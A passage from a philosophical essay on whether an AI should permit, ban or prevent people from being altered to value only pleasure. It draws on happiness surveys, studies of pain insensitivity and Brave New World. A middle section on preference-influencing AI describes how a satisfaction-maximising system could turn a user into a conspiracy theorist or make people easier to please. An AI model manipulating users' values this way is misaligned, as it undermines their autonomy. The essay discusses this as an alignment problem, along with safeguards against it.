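We can ignore it and still have good reasons to think her recovery was right. She may have wanted to stop while she was drinking, and she probably cared about her health and her children both before and after. Some drinkers never wanted to stop, but even they usually keep other values they can use to judge the change. Someone who cares only about how she feels has no such values left. So a lack of regret doesn't show that a change was wrong, but it means we need evidence from before the change or from values that survived it.

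The AI could also make the widow content for a month, let the effect wear off completely, and ask her again once she missed her husband. By then she could regret the change, so if she wanted the contentment back, and not just because of a craving, her answer would be much better evidence than anything she said during the month. The inability to regret a permanent change is therefore a reason to refuse it to someone who hasn't tried a temporary one, but it doesn't justify a complete ban on helping.

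### What other people lose

The widow's friends would also be affected. A friend who cared only about feeling good would stop visiting you in hospital once the visits became unpleasant. Courts and laboratories rely on people who will do tedious or upsetting work because they care whether the result is true. Hedonists can share the worry about losing such people, since those who live for pleasure still need hospitals and medicines.

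Each person who changes may also give others less reason to stay as they are. In Weijers's online survey, having family and friends who had already accepted an experience machine raised the share of people who favoured one from 42 to 68 per cent. Suppose the share of people willing to change rises steadily from the lower figure to the higher one as more people change. If x is the share who end up changing, then:

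x = 0.42 + 0.26x, so x ≈ 0.57

About 15 people in every 100 would change only because others had. Everyone who changed would have consented, but those 15 might have preferred a world in which nobody could change, and so might the 43 who stayed as they were.

Still, people already leave their friends for monasteries and jobs abroad, and we don't give the friends a veto. A capable AI might also run hospitals and laboratories, so that they no longer depended on what people cared about, though it could less easily replace a parent. The argument justifies refusing people whose children still need them, and perhaps limiting how many people change at once, but not refusing everyone.

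### When a whole population changes

Other people can still notice what the widow has lost if only she changes, but nobody will be able to if everyone does. Many separate choices could lead to that outcome, and the mistake would be equally hard to detect whether a drug company or an AI had caused it. The loss of variety is therefore a reason for a duty to prevent such a change, as well as for the two bans.

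After a complete hedonic collapse, nobody would want to know the truth for its own sake, so people would look for a mistake only if they enjoyed looking or expected to feel better for it. Societies have lost other kinds of variety without much harm. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, for example, and we don't preserve slaveholding in case abolition was an error. But people who reject slavery can still read its defenders and check their reasoning, and some of them want to know the truth for its own sake.

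Most people could come to value only pleasure without removing this safeguard, as long as a minority who valued other things remained and had enough influence to reverse the change. An AI could protect that minority without stopping anyone else from changing, though it would have to act if so many people wanted to change that no minority would be left.

### Guarding competent adults

An AI with the full duty would have to supervise adults who can run their own lives. It would need to know which drugs they took and judge whether a meditation retreat was calming them or narrowing their values. It would sometimes be wrong, and the people it stopped might have nobody to appeal to. Yudkowsky's reasons for refusing the pill also count against such an AI, since he objects to outside powers arranging people's lives. Armstrong notes that many people would reject, on principle, any values a machine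 calculated for them.

People could instead appoint their own guardians. A reader of *Devil's Offers* recalls the "Werewolf Contracts" in Wright's *The Golden Age*, which let you authorise someone to keep you, by force if necessary, from addictions and other changes to your mind. If the widow had signed one, an AI that stopped her surgeon would be carrying out her own decision. But she might have signed it before her husband died, without knowing how bad the grief would be, and her present values may favour the surgeon. A contract she could cancel with a year's notice would protect her from a decision made on one bad night without binding her for life.

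Young children can't sign contracts, and they have few settled values for an AI to respect. If a father wanted a surgeon to alter his daughter so that she would only ever care about pleasure, an AI could stop him without overriding his choices about his own life. She would probably grow up content, so the AI could not wait for her to complain.

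## The case for permitting the change when people choose it

An AI could stop the father because the life he wanted to alter was his daughter's. When an adult wants to alter her own life, the same reasoning favours letting her. Competent adults may refuse blood transfusions, marry people their friends distrust and give all their money to a church. They have to understand the choice and make it freely, but they don't have to prove that their reasons are good. If an adult may make life-or-death choices based on a religion that most people reject, she can reasonably ask why she may not base this one on hedonism.

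Many pluralists count autonomy as part of what is good for people, so they should take this seriously. But they can object that someone who chooses the change uses their autonomy once in order to give it up. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives, but made an exception for anyone who wanted to sell himself into slavery, because he thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. The comparison is only partly apt, because a woman who cares only about pleasure still makes her own decisions and does not have to obey someone else, as a slave does. Mill's exception fits her better if the change also leaves her unable to reconsider.

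### A ban that nobody could repeal

A ban would protect today's values even if they were mistaken. When people stop believing in a law, juries can refuse to convict and parliaments can repeal it, but an AI built to enforce a ban might go on enforcing it. This would be value lock-in, in which one set of values controls a society and cannot be changed. If hedonism is true, people would go on suffering for things that were never good for them in themselves.

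Permission can lock values in too, since people who have lost every aim but pleasure have no reason to want the others back. But people would make the change one at a time, so everyone else could watch what happens and tighten the rules. Under a ban, nobody finds out how the change would have gone. Lock-in is a serious objection only to a permanent ban, because a pluralist could answer most of it by making the ban lapse after, say, 20 years unless people voted to renew it.

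Even a temporary ban would be hard on people in pain. Suppose a stroke has left a man with burning pain that no drug relieves. He used to sing in a choir but no longer wants to. He asks the AI to make him permanently content, whatever else he stops caring about. If the AI refuses for the sake of his singing, he will suffer for something he doesn't want. On Lin's and Parfit's versions of pluralism, singing does him little good until he cares about it again.

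But the pain may be why he stopped caring. If the AI could remove it without changing the rest of his mind, he might return to the choir. His case is a very good reason to relieve pain, but it supports permitting the wider change only if nothing less will help, or if he still wants the change once he is comfortable.

### The reversal test

Opponents of the change may also be attached to the present amount of suffering just because it is what we have now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for this status quo bias. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their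 own service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable supply.

Their main application is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. The test goes like this:

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask her whether lowering it would have good ones.
3. If she says no, she must think that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
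4. Few of the possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if today's level were one. She therefore has to explain why it is.
5. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test only shifts the burden of proof to those who oppose a change, and they can meet it in several ways. Natural selection may have already set the quantity near its best level, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption of changing it may outweigh the benefits, which may be why the United States keeps its old units of measurement. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Or the change may be so great that it replaces the people it was meant to benefit with different people.

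The test also applies to suffering. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to have less suffering than now must either think more would be good, which hardly anyone does, or explain why the present level is right. Natural selection is a poor explanation, because it favours whatever leaves the most descendants, whether or not they are happy. The present level is also recent. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics only since the 1840s, and few people would want to return to surgery without them.

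A pluralist can pass the test by denying that the present level is right. Suppose that suffering is sometimes the price of love or of difficult work, but that each extra unit buys less of them. Let s be the amount of suffering in a life, and suppose that the life's score is:

W = 4√s − s

If people now have s = 6, they score about 3.8. Raising s to 7 would lower the score to about 3.6, and cutting it to 4 would raise the score to 4, the maximum. So this pluralist wants less suffering than there is now, but she would oppose removing all of it, because the score would then be zero. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. The pluralist also still has to show that suffering produces these goods, because the formula is invented and isn't evidence that it does.

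Their double reversal test is harder to answer. In a version adapted to suffering, a chemical leaks into the water and makes everyone a little sadder. Doctors have a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect, and people sensibly take it. Years later the chemical is about to wash out, which will leave everyone a little less sad than before the leak. Surely we should not pour more in to prevent this. But then we seem to have good reason to give people the treatment even if there has never been a leak, since the result is the same.

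If we repeat the story often enough, almost no sadness remains, and a pluralist has to say where she would have stopped. She could stop when the treatment begins to weaken people's attachments, much as the widow, by her original values, would have stopped after one step. From then on, she would want a treatment whose effects end when the chemical wears off. The treatment in the story is permanent, but an AI might be able to provide a temporary one.

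### Pearce's gradients of pleasure

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks we could abolish suffering without giving up our other aims. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he published online in 1995, he proposed using biotechnology to do this for all sentient life. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but their feelings would range from mild pleasure to enormous pleasure.

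Pearce argues that a drop in pleasure could make us take a hand off a hot stove, just as pain does. This is his answer to the usual objection that we need pain. Take the walker who had to choose between seven hours at home, which came to 7, and a wet climb, which came to 10. If we add 11 to every hour, her three miserable hours go from −2 to +9, home comes to 84 and the climb to 87. The climb is still better by 3, and she never feels bad. If we instead fixed every hour at +20, both choices would come to 140 and her feelings would give her no reason to prefer either, which is why Pearce wants gradations of pleasure rather than uniform bliss.

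Pearce's proposal would change how people feel while they pursue their aims, but not the aims themselves. A mathematician whose worst day is pleasant can still want to prove a theorem for its own sake, and can still be disappointed, in that she feels much less good, when the proof fails. So the proposal need not lead people to value only happiness. But an AI that carried it out could still optimise only for happiness, protecting the mathematician's interest in theorems only while that interest kept her happy.

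It is unclear whether a small pleasure could be as urgent as a pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but they lack the signal entirely, whereas Pearce wants to keep a version of it. People might also get used to the new range until its lower end felt bad. Grief is a harder case. Some sadness is already partly pleasant, as when we listen to a sad song, so perhaps the widow could miss her husband without suffering. But if being hurt by his absence is part of her attachment to him, Pearce would be offering her something else in its place.

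### An engineered cycle

*Wireheading Done Right* shares Pearce's aim of keeping people always above zero and describes in more detail how this might work. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, which comes from stimulants, exercise and anticipation; slow, which comes from opioids, massage and hugs; and spiritual, which people seek through philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. Drugs that produce the fast or slow kind work less well with each use and leave people anxious or low afterwards. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but some people who use them neglect everything else.

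Removing these side effects would not be enough. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person happens to be doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Fast euphoria also shrinks their sense of themselves to the present, so a woman who could normally plan for her retirement in 2059 can't think beyond the next few hours. Too much slow euphoria makes people unproductive, and spiritual euphoria can leave them with bizarre beliefs.

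The essay's solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes another easier to feel. An imaginary couple, Link and Leona, are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They never feel bad or want to stay in one state for long. They can also perceive their surroundings accurately, break out of mental loops and resist mind control.

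No one has made a brain cycle through three kinds of bliss, or done anything like it. The supporting data come from a social network where hundreds of thousands of users chose words for their moods from a list of 176. Users who gave religious or spiritual reasons for a good mood tended to stay in one for longer. This may mean that some people can partly avoid the usual return to their normal mood, but it doesn't show whether the cycle is possible.

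People can also have varied pleasures without having varied aims. According to the essay, people should keep producing useful information partly so that they can compete with "pure replicators", beings that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying. Link and Leona have undergone hedonic collapse if they help others only to stay solvent and happy, however varied their days are, but not if they would help even when it left them slightly less happy.

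### When an AI creates the preference it satisfies

So far the person has come to the AI already wanting the change. But an AI can also cause a preference and then satisfy it, and the person may be sincerely grateful. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's scores for the AI's actions depend on her state of mind, which those actions can alter.

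In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to normal. In his normal state, he gives 10 to leaving him alone and −100 to showing him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to leaving him alone and 100 to showing him the theories. Suppose he starts out normal and the AI acts once a day. Its total score depends on which Bob does the scoring:

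| Whose scores count | 2 days, never shown | 2 days, always shown | 10 days, never shown | 10 days, always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 20 | −200 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is each day | 20 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

His earlier preferences imply that the AI should always leave him alone, and his later ones that it should always show him the theories. His continuously updated preferences imply that it should leave him alone if it has only two days but convert him if it has three or more, because he objects only on the first day and approves on all the others.

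Going by the earlier preferences also causes problems. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have to keep him one and undo any recovery. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then rate every step −10.

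We can't tell from the scores alone which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch when she is tired but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Many people would trust the later Diana and the earlier Bob. To explain why, they have to appeal to their views of exercise and conspiracy theories, or to how each change happened. A hedonist and a pluralist would disagree in the same way about whether the contented widow is more like Diana or Bob.

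The AI may also have a reason to cause the change. In a simple version of the model, it can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. An AI that maximises her day-by-day satisfaction will make the switch if the new preferences are easier to satisfy and it plans far enough ahead. Someone who wants only pleasure may be very easy to satisfy, since the AI no longer has to help her find real friends or worthwhile work. Making the AI plan over shorter periods doesn't reliably help, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, produce results immediately.

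Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI might follow, and find that each either encourages bad influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious standards permits a plan only if it ranks at least as high as the AI doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The widow's first step would pass by all the weights she held along the way, but the whole change would fail, because it takes her from 11 to 8 by her original weights. If she had wanted the whole change from the start, it could pass too. But a capable AI could give her almost any preferences, and some of those would rule out every plan. The standard is more useful if we count only the preferences she has before the change and those she would have after it.

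Later work considers how preferences form as well as which ones to count. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern an AI's long-term influence on what people value. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. They also distinguish passing wants from lasting commitments. The widow's wish to stop hurting may be a passing want, even if she feels it every day, while her attachment to her husband is a commitment. If the two conflict, her wish for relief alone shouldn't determine whether she gives up the attachment.

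### Conditions for a valid choice

Since the AI can shape the preferences it acts on, her consent should count only if the AI has not steered her towards the change. Armstrong's test, based on what she would think if the AI had not influenced her, will be hard to apply once people talk to such systems every day. Designers can more easily stop the AI from raising the subject or choosing which arguments she sees. They should also give it no credit for any satisfaction the change produces, so that it gains nothing from her agreement.

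Even asking her can influence her. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Someone other than the AI should therefore ask her several times, in different words. If her answer depends on the wording, she has not made up her mind. Many people may want this kind of protection. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), respondents disliked attempts to influence users more than any other behaviour, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But only 18 per cent objected, and they were not judging a treatment that would change what they cared about.

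She should also have a month's trial, and decide after the effect has worn off. A trial has its own bias, because people often come to value what they have chosen, especially if they had no firm preference before. She could reduce this bias by spending another month on an ordinary treatment for grief and then comparing the two.

The change should also be reversible, but that helps little if the person will never want to reverse it. It would be safer for the effect to wear off after, say, a year, so that the person can decide whether to renew it with their old values restored. For the widow, this would bring back her grief every year. For the man with the burning pain, the AI could restore his interest in clocks and music without restoring the pain, and then ask him whether to renew the change. This may be impossible for the widow, because restoring her attachment would also restore her grief.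 Lengthening the interval after each renewal would make her grief return less often, but it would also make a mistake harder to undo.

Other people's needs can justify delay even when someone meets all these conditions. A parent who wants the change should wait until her children are grown, or accept a version that leaves her love for them intact. Pearce's proposal, if it works, would satisfy this condition more easily because parents would keep their other aims.

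If hedonism is true, waiting deprives people of happiness, and its only benefit is protection from mistakes. That is a reason to adjust the conditions to each person's situation. A healthy 25-year-old woman with only minor discontents can wait for years, since she has little to escape and a great deal to lose if she is wrong. A man with three weeks to live and pain that nothing else relieves should not have to spend that time on trials.

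## Do people want some suffering in their lives?

Hardly anyone would choose the dying man's pain. But when researchers ask people to describe an ideal life, most include some sadness or difficulty. Whether this is awkward for a hedonist depends on why they include it.

People may accept suffering as a means to something else, as a dental patient does. They may value something that suffering is part of, as a widow does if being hurt by her husband's absence is part of loving him. Or they may want suffering for its own sake, and so prefer a life with more of it even if it brings them nothing else.

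Hedonists expect people to accept suffering as a means to an end. They have more trouble with a widow who wants to go on loving her husband and so turns down a future that would feel better. The hardest case for them would be someone who wanted suffering for its own sake, since they think pain is bad in itself for everyone.

To tell these motives apart, we could offer people the same good without the suffering. Suppose the widow can choose between three futures, with p for pleasure minus pain and k for non-hedonic goods, as before:

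| What the AI does | p | k |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her grief and her attachment alone | 4 | 7 |
| Removes the hurt and keeps the attachment whole | 10 | 7 |
| Removes the hurt and most of the attachment | 10 | 2 |

If she cares only about how she feels, she will be indifferent between the last two. If she values the attachment and sees the hurt as a side effect, she will want the hurt removed and the attachment kept. If she wants suffering for itself, she may still choose to be left alone, but she may also choose this because she thinks the middle option is impossible. Researchers would therefore have to count how many people refused and ask them why.

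### How much happiness people call ideal

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how much happiness and sadness they would choose to have, on a scale from 0 (only sadness, never happiness) to 100 (only happiness, never sadness). Fewer than one in ten chose 100. They also asked about pleasure, health, freedom and self-esteem, and people's ideal levels were generally about 70 or 80.

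These answers are only weak evidence that people want their lives to be about a quarter sad. Only a little over a third of respondents chose complete health, and the rest presumably didn't want to be slightly ill. Some people choose less than 100 because they avoid the ends of any scale, or feel that it would be greedy to ask for everything. Still, far more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness, so people seem to have reservations about unbroken happiness in particular.

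Hornsey and colleagues expected people to have more moderate ideals in cultures shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, where many see good and bad experiences as depending on each other. They repeated the survey in 27 countries, with 5,650 people after excluding those who failed an attention check. The average ideal across the five scales was about 72 in these cultures and 78 elsewhere. If people choose some sadness because they think happiness depends on it, they are accepting it as a means, and a hedonist can agree with them. But the survey did not directly measure whether people thought this way.

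When Hornsey and colleagues asked people in the first survey how long they would like to live if they aged normally, the median answer was 90 years. When they added a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose to 120, and 29.3 per cent wanted to live forever. So people had given lower answers partly because they wanted to avoid old age. Hornsey and colleagues did not ask a similar pair of questions about happiness. The second question could promise that a life without sadness would not dull people's joys or weaken their attachments. If many more people then chose 100 for happiness, we would know that they had mostly been worried about those side effects.

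Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two large studies that asked people in 61 countries how satisfied with their lives they would ideally be. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, they conclude that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be ‘happy’, study finds*, 86 per cent of participants in Germany said that ideal happiness meant being at least "very happy", while in Japan, Ghana, Pakistan and some other countries at least 70 per cent placed the ideal below that.

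The two sets of results agree about Japan but not about Germany. In the 27-country survey, Germans averaged only 72 across the five scales, compared with 84 for Mexicans and 82 for Indonesians. The scales covered more than happiness, so both surveys may be right, but the ideals people report clearly depend a good deal on what they are asked. Life satisfaction is also a poor guide to suffering, since someone who has suffered a great deal can still be very satisfied with their life.

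A hedonist could share some of the reasons for moderation that Science in Poland reports. In many societies, people associate great happiness with selfishness, carelessness or tempting fate. Someone who wants less happiness because she expects too much of it to bring suffering later still wants to avoid suffering.

### Choosing a less happy life

A more direct approach is to ask people to choose between two lives, then ask which would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), with 2,699 people drawn from a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, they chose between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six.

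On average, people chose the option they thought would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions tended to go in the same direction. Among the Cornell students who expected to be happier in one of two jobs, 23 per cent preferred the better-paid job even though they expected to be happier in the one that allowed more sleep, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. The gap was widest when students had to choose between following their interests and a more practical career, where 35 per cent chose the career even though they expected it to make them less happy.

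These students' willingness to give up happiness doesn't show that they wanted to suffer. One scenario comes closer to testing this. It offered a choice between an easier, better-paid career and one with more sacrifices that would bring fame and influence after death. If people valued hardship as part of a great achievement, we might expect many to choose the harder career even if they thought it would make them less happy. Only 8 per cent of the Cornell students made that choice, while 17 per cent chose the easier career even though they thought the harder one would make them happier.

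Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than anything else. A sense of purpose came next, with about a quarter as much weight as happiness, followed by control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. This is good evidence that people want more than their own happiness. But many students said they were trading short-lived happiness for long-term success, or their own happiness for that of family and friends. A hedonist can say that the first group may have looked further ahead when choosing than when predicting their happiness, and that the second group cared about other people's pleasure.

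In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) offered people a psychologically rich life as an alternative to a happy or a meaningful one. *A psychologically rich life* (2021) describes such a life as full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Almost 4,000 people in nine countries took part, according to *An Infectious Silver Lining*. Between 50 and 70 per cent described their ideal life as happy, and between 25 and 38 per cent as meaningful. Quartz reports that when people could pick only one kind of life, the happy life was the most popular choice in every country, while the share who picked the rich life ranged from 7 per cent in Singapore to 17 per cent in Germany.

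Even the people who chose the rich life may have chosen it for pleasure. *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life* reports that Oishi's team described the happy life as also "stable, simple and comfortable", and the rich life as eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising. A hedonist who gets bored easily could prefer the rich life without wanting to suffer.

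Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life, and a Psychologically Rich Life*, examined which emotions went with each kind of life in two studies, of 158 and 435 people. Grief was among the best markers of a psychologically rich life in both. People with rich lives were also less dejected in the first study and less unhappy in the second, so their grief was not just a sign of general misery. This fits the idea that grief is part of something people value, but it also fits the possibility that people who love many others have more people to lose, and would gladly love them without the grief.

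### Anger, sad music and chillies

The psychologist Maya Tamir has studied people who want to feel unpleasant emotions. In 2008, she, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross told participants they were about to play either a violent, confrontational computer game or a peaceful one. Those expecting the confrontational game were more inclined to listen to music that would make them angry. Anger also improved performance in that game. These people wanted anger as a means of winning, and would presumably have chosen a more pleasant means if it had worked just as well.

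A larger study by Tamir, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues (2017) is harder to explain this way. They asked about 2,300 university students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Most wanted more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones, but about 10 per cent wanted to feel more anger or hatred than they did. Tamir's example is someone who reads about child abuse, feels nothing and thinks she ought to be angry. She wants to feel angry because anger is part of caring about the children, so a pill that made her help them while feeling cheerful might not satisfy her.

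Students who felt the emotions they wanted also tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, even when the emotions were unpleasant. A hedonist can take this as a sign that the anger leaves them happier in the end. But the study was correlational, so it doesn't show that feeling the emotions they wanted caused these differences. The only unpleasant emotions it measured were anger and hatred, so we can't infer from it that people want to be sad, ashamed or afraid.

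Some people seek out sadness. In 2015, Yael Millgram, Tamir and colleagues found that depressed people were more likely than others to choose sad music, which suggested that they might want to stay sad. Sunkyung Yoon and colleagues (2020) got the same result with 38 depressed women and 38 others, and then asked them for their reasons. The depressed women mostly said that sad music was calming or soothing, so they were choosing it at least partly to feel better.

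Much of what people do for fun looks like suffering from the outside. *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) lists 29 activities that are unpleasant at first but that many people come to enjoy, including being frightened, exhausting yourself, eating things that burn the mouth and looking at disgusting things. The paper calls it benign masochism when you enjoy an experience that your body wrongly treats as a threat. *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy* (Gilmore, 2025) describes two stages. The experience first causes good and bad feelings together, and the person then enjoys the combination from a certain distance.

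Of all these results, benign masochism looks most like a desire for suffering, but it gives a hedonist the least trouble. Chilli lovers would turn down a chilli that didn't burn, but that doesn't show they want the burn for itself, because without it they would lose the pleasure too. To find out whether they want to suffer, we would have to offer them the same enjoyment from a milder pepper, or ask whether they would still eat chillies if they stopped enjoying them. On the attitude account, the burn is itself a pleasure for anyone who likes it, while on the felt-quality account it may be an unpleasant part of an experience that is pleasant overall.

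### Shocks in an empty room

In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues published an experiment in which people sat alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had tried the shock beforehand, and the researchers counted only the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid another. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves anyway, usually a few times, although one man pressed the button 190 times.

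A hedonist can explain this simply, since boredom is unpleasant too. If 15 minutes of boredom feel like −3, and a brief shock feels like −1 but brings 2 units of relief, pressing the button leaves the person 1 unit better off. Some people may also have been curious whether the shock was as bad as they remembered.

Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016) tested the boredom explanation by showing 69 people a dull, sad or neutral film for an hour and letting them shock themselves while they watched. Those who saw the dull film gave themselves more and stronger shocks than those who saw the neutral film, while the sad film had no such effect. This suggests that people will hurt themselves a little to escape monotony. In a study without shocks, Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2019) found that people in 11 countries enjoyed sitting and thinking less than reading or other solitary activities.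 If Wilson's participants had also had a book, most of them would probably not have shocked themselves.

### Effort that people don't want to save

People usually avoid effort when they can get the same reward without it. But they also climb mountains, do crosswords and build their own furniture. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews the evidence and argues that people both avoid effort and value it. Effort can make a result seem more valuable, and people sometimes seek it out.

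Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box would pay an average of 78 cents for it, while people given the same box ready-made offered 48 cents. But in another experiment, people who had to stop before the box was finished offered much less than those who completed it. So people valued having made something, or enjoyed looking at what they had made, rather than valuing the toil itself.

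Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants and found that people tended to have more unpleasant feelings when a task took more mental effort. So people who choose hard tasks are generally accepting some discomfort. They may also learn to like effort. Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022) rewarded some people for how much effort they put into a task, and these people later chose harder arithmetic problems without being offered a reward. A hedonist can say that these people now find effort pleasant, or at least expect something good from it, because it was rewarded before.

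Suppose a climber could take a pill that stopped the strain from feeling bad but left the climb just as difficult. Her legs would still fail if she trained badly, and she could still fall. If she takes the pill, she wanted the achievement and put up with the suffering. If she refuses because climbing without discomfort would be too easy to count as an achievement, she values an achievement that includes suffering. We would learn little from her refusing a helicopter to the summit, because the helicopter would take away the climb as well as the discomfort.

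Long-distance runners face a rough version of this choice. Many take ibuprofen during races, so they are glad to lose some of the pain as long as they still have to cover the distance. Others might say that enduring pain is the point of the race. Social motives complicate the test further. CHIBE's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods* points out that choosing to suffer can show other people how tough we are. Someone who runs to prove her toughness needs the pain, even if she sees it only as a means.

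### People who feel little or no pain

A pill that removed suffering and changed nothing else may be impossible. People who have never felt pain, or feel very little, give us some idea of what depends on pain.

In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six members of three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They felt touch and warmth normally. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them as small children. The researchers had first heard of a boy from the same region who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping from a roof.

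Pain protects people, but if Pearce is right, they need only the information it gives them, not the hurt. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to provide that information without pain to leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands. His team built gloves with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when a patient gripped something too hard, but patients often ignored the warnings. When the team used an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling instead, patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. Brand gave up on the project. His patients needed a warning that was hard to ignore, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace pain with a drop in pleasure. A capable AI might find a better solution, perhaps by stopping a person's hand before it reached the stove.

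Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) asked whether people need to have felt pain to understand it in others. They compared 12 people born insensitive to pain with a group who felt it normally. The 12 were about as good at recognising pain in faces, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without seeing the injured person's reaction. Those of the 12 with more emotional empathy judged such injuries better. The 12 had apparently learned much of what the others knew about pain without feeling it.

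These people could all still feel sad or afraid. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, feels unusually little pain or anxiety. Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that most patients find very painful. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019 that she has two genetic variants affecting an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She had the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a car accident.

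Cameron has taught, married and raised two children. Her life is an apparent counterexample to the view that a person must suffer a good deal in order to love people or do worthwhile work. But because of her condition, she has often burned or cut herself without noticing, and a hip joint deteriorated badly before she knew anything was wrong. She also reports memory lapses, although these may be unrelated to how rarely she suffers.

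She is only one person, and much of what we know about her feelings comes from her own reports. She lives among people who do feel pain and anxiety, who can warn her and who made the medicine she relies on. Her questionnaires also don't show that she has never grieved. Her case is therefore good evidence that a full human life needs much less suffering than most people have, but we can't learn from it whether the widow could lose all her grief and still love her husband in the same way.

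### The right to be unhappy

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a World State keeps its citizens content with conditioning, casual sex and a drug called soma. John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare, tells Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, that he wants poetry, danger, freedom and goodness rather than comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming "the right to be unhappy". When Mond adds that this includes the rights to have cancer, catch typhoid and live in fear of tomorrow, John says he claims them all.

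Mond bundles together things that a society can have separately. It can have poetry without typhoid, and most of us want to live in a society that has both Shakespeare and vaccines. John would have done better to accept the vaccines and refuse the soma. The novel also makes the World State easy to reject, because it has got rid of family, science and serious art along with pain. A reader who sides with John may object to those losses without wanting to suffer.

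Mond offers a fairer test when he describes the Violent Passion Surrogate, a monthly treatment that floods citizens' bodies with adrenaline. It gives them all the benefits of great rage and fear without the inconveniences. John answers that he likes the inconveniences. He might mean that he wants suffering for itself. More plausibly, he thinks Othello's passion is worth having only because it is about Desdemona, whereas the treatment produces a passion about nothing. A hedonist would have to say that this makes no difference, provided the treatment feels at least as good.

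Yudkowsky discusses a similar worry in *Serious Stories* (2009). Writers learn that stories are about people's pain and that nearly every scene should make matters worse. He once assumed that nobody could write a story about a future in which everything had gone well, because nobody in it would be hurt. This alarmed him because if a story in which nothing goes wrong is painful to read, living such a life might be painful too.

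But we can enjoy reading about a shipwreck because we aren't drowning, which is another example of Rozin's benign masochism. We don't have that distance from our own lives. Editors also choose stories that hold strangers' attention, and many good lives wouldn't. Most novelists, for example, wouldn't write about a couple who stayed fond of each other for fifty years without any trouble. Stories do suggest that we want difficulty and the chance of failure, but Pearce's mathematician, who never feels bad, would still have both.

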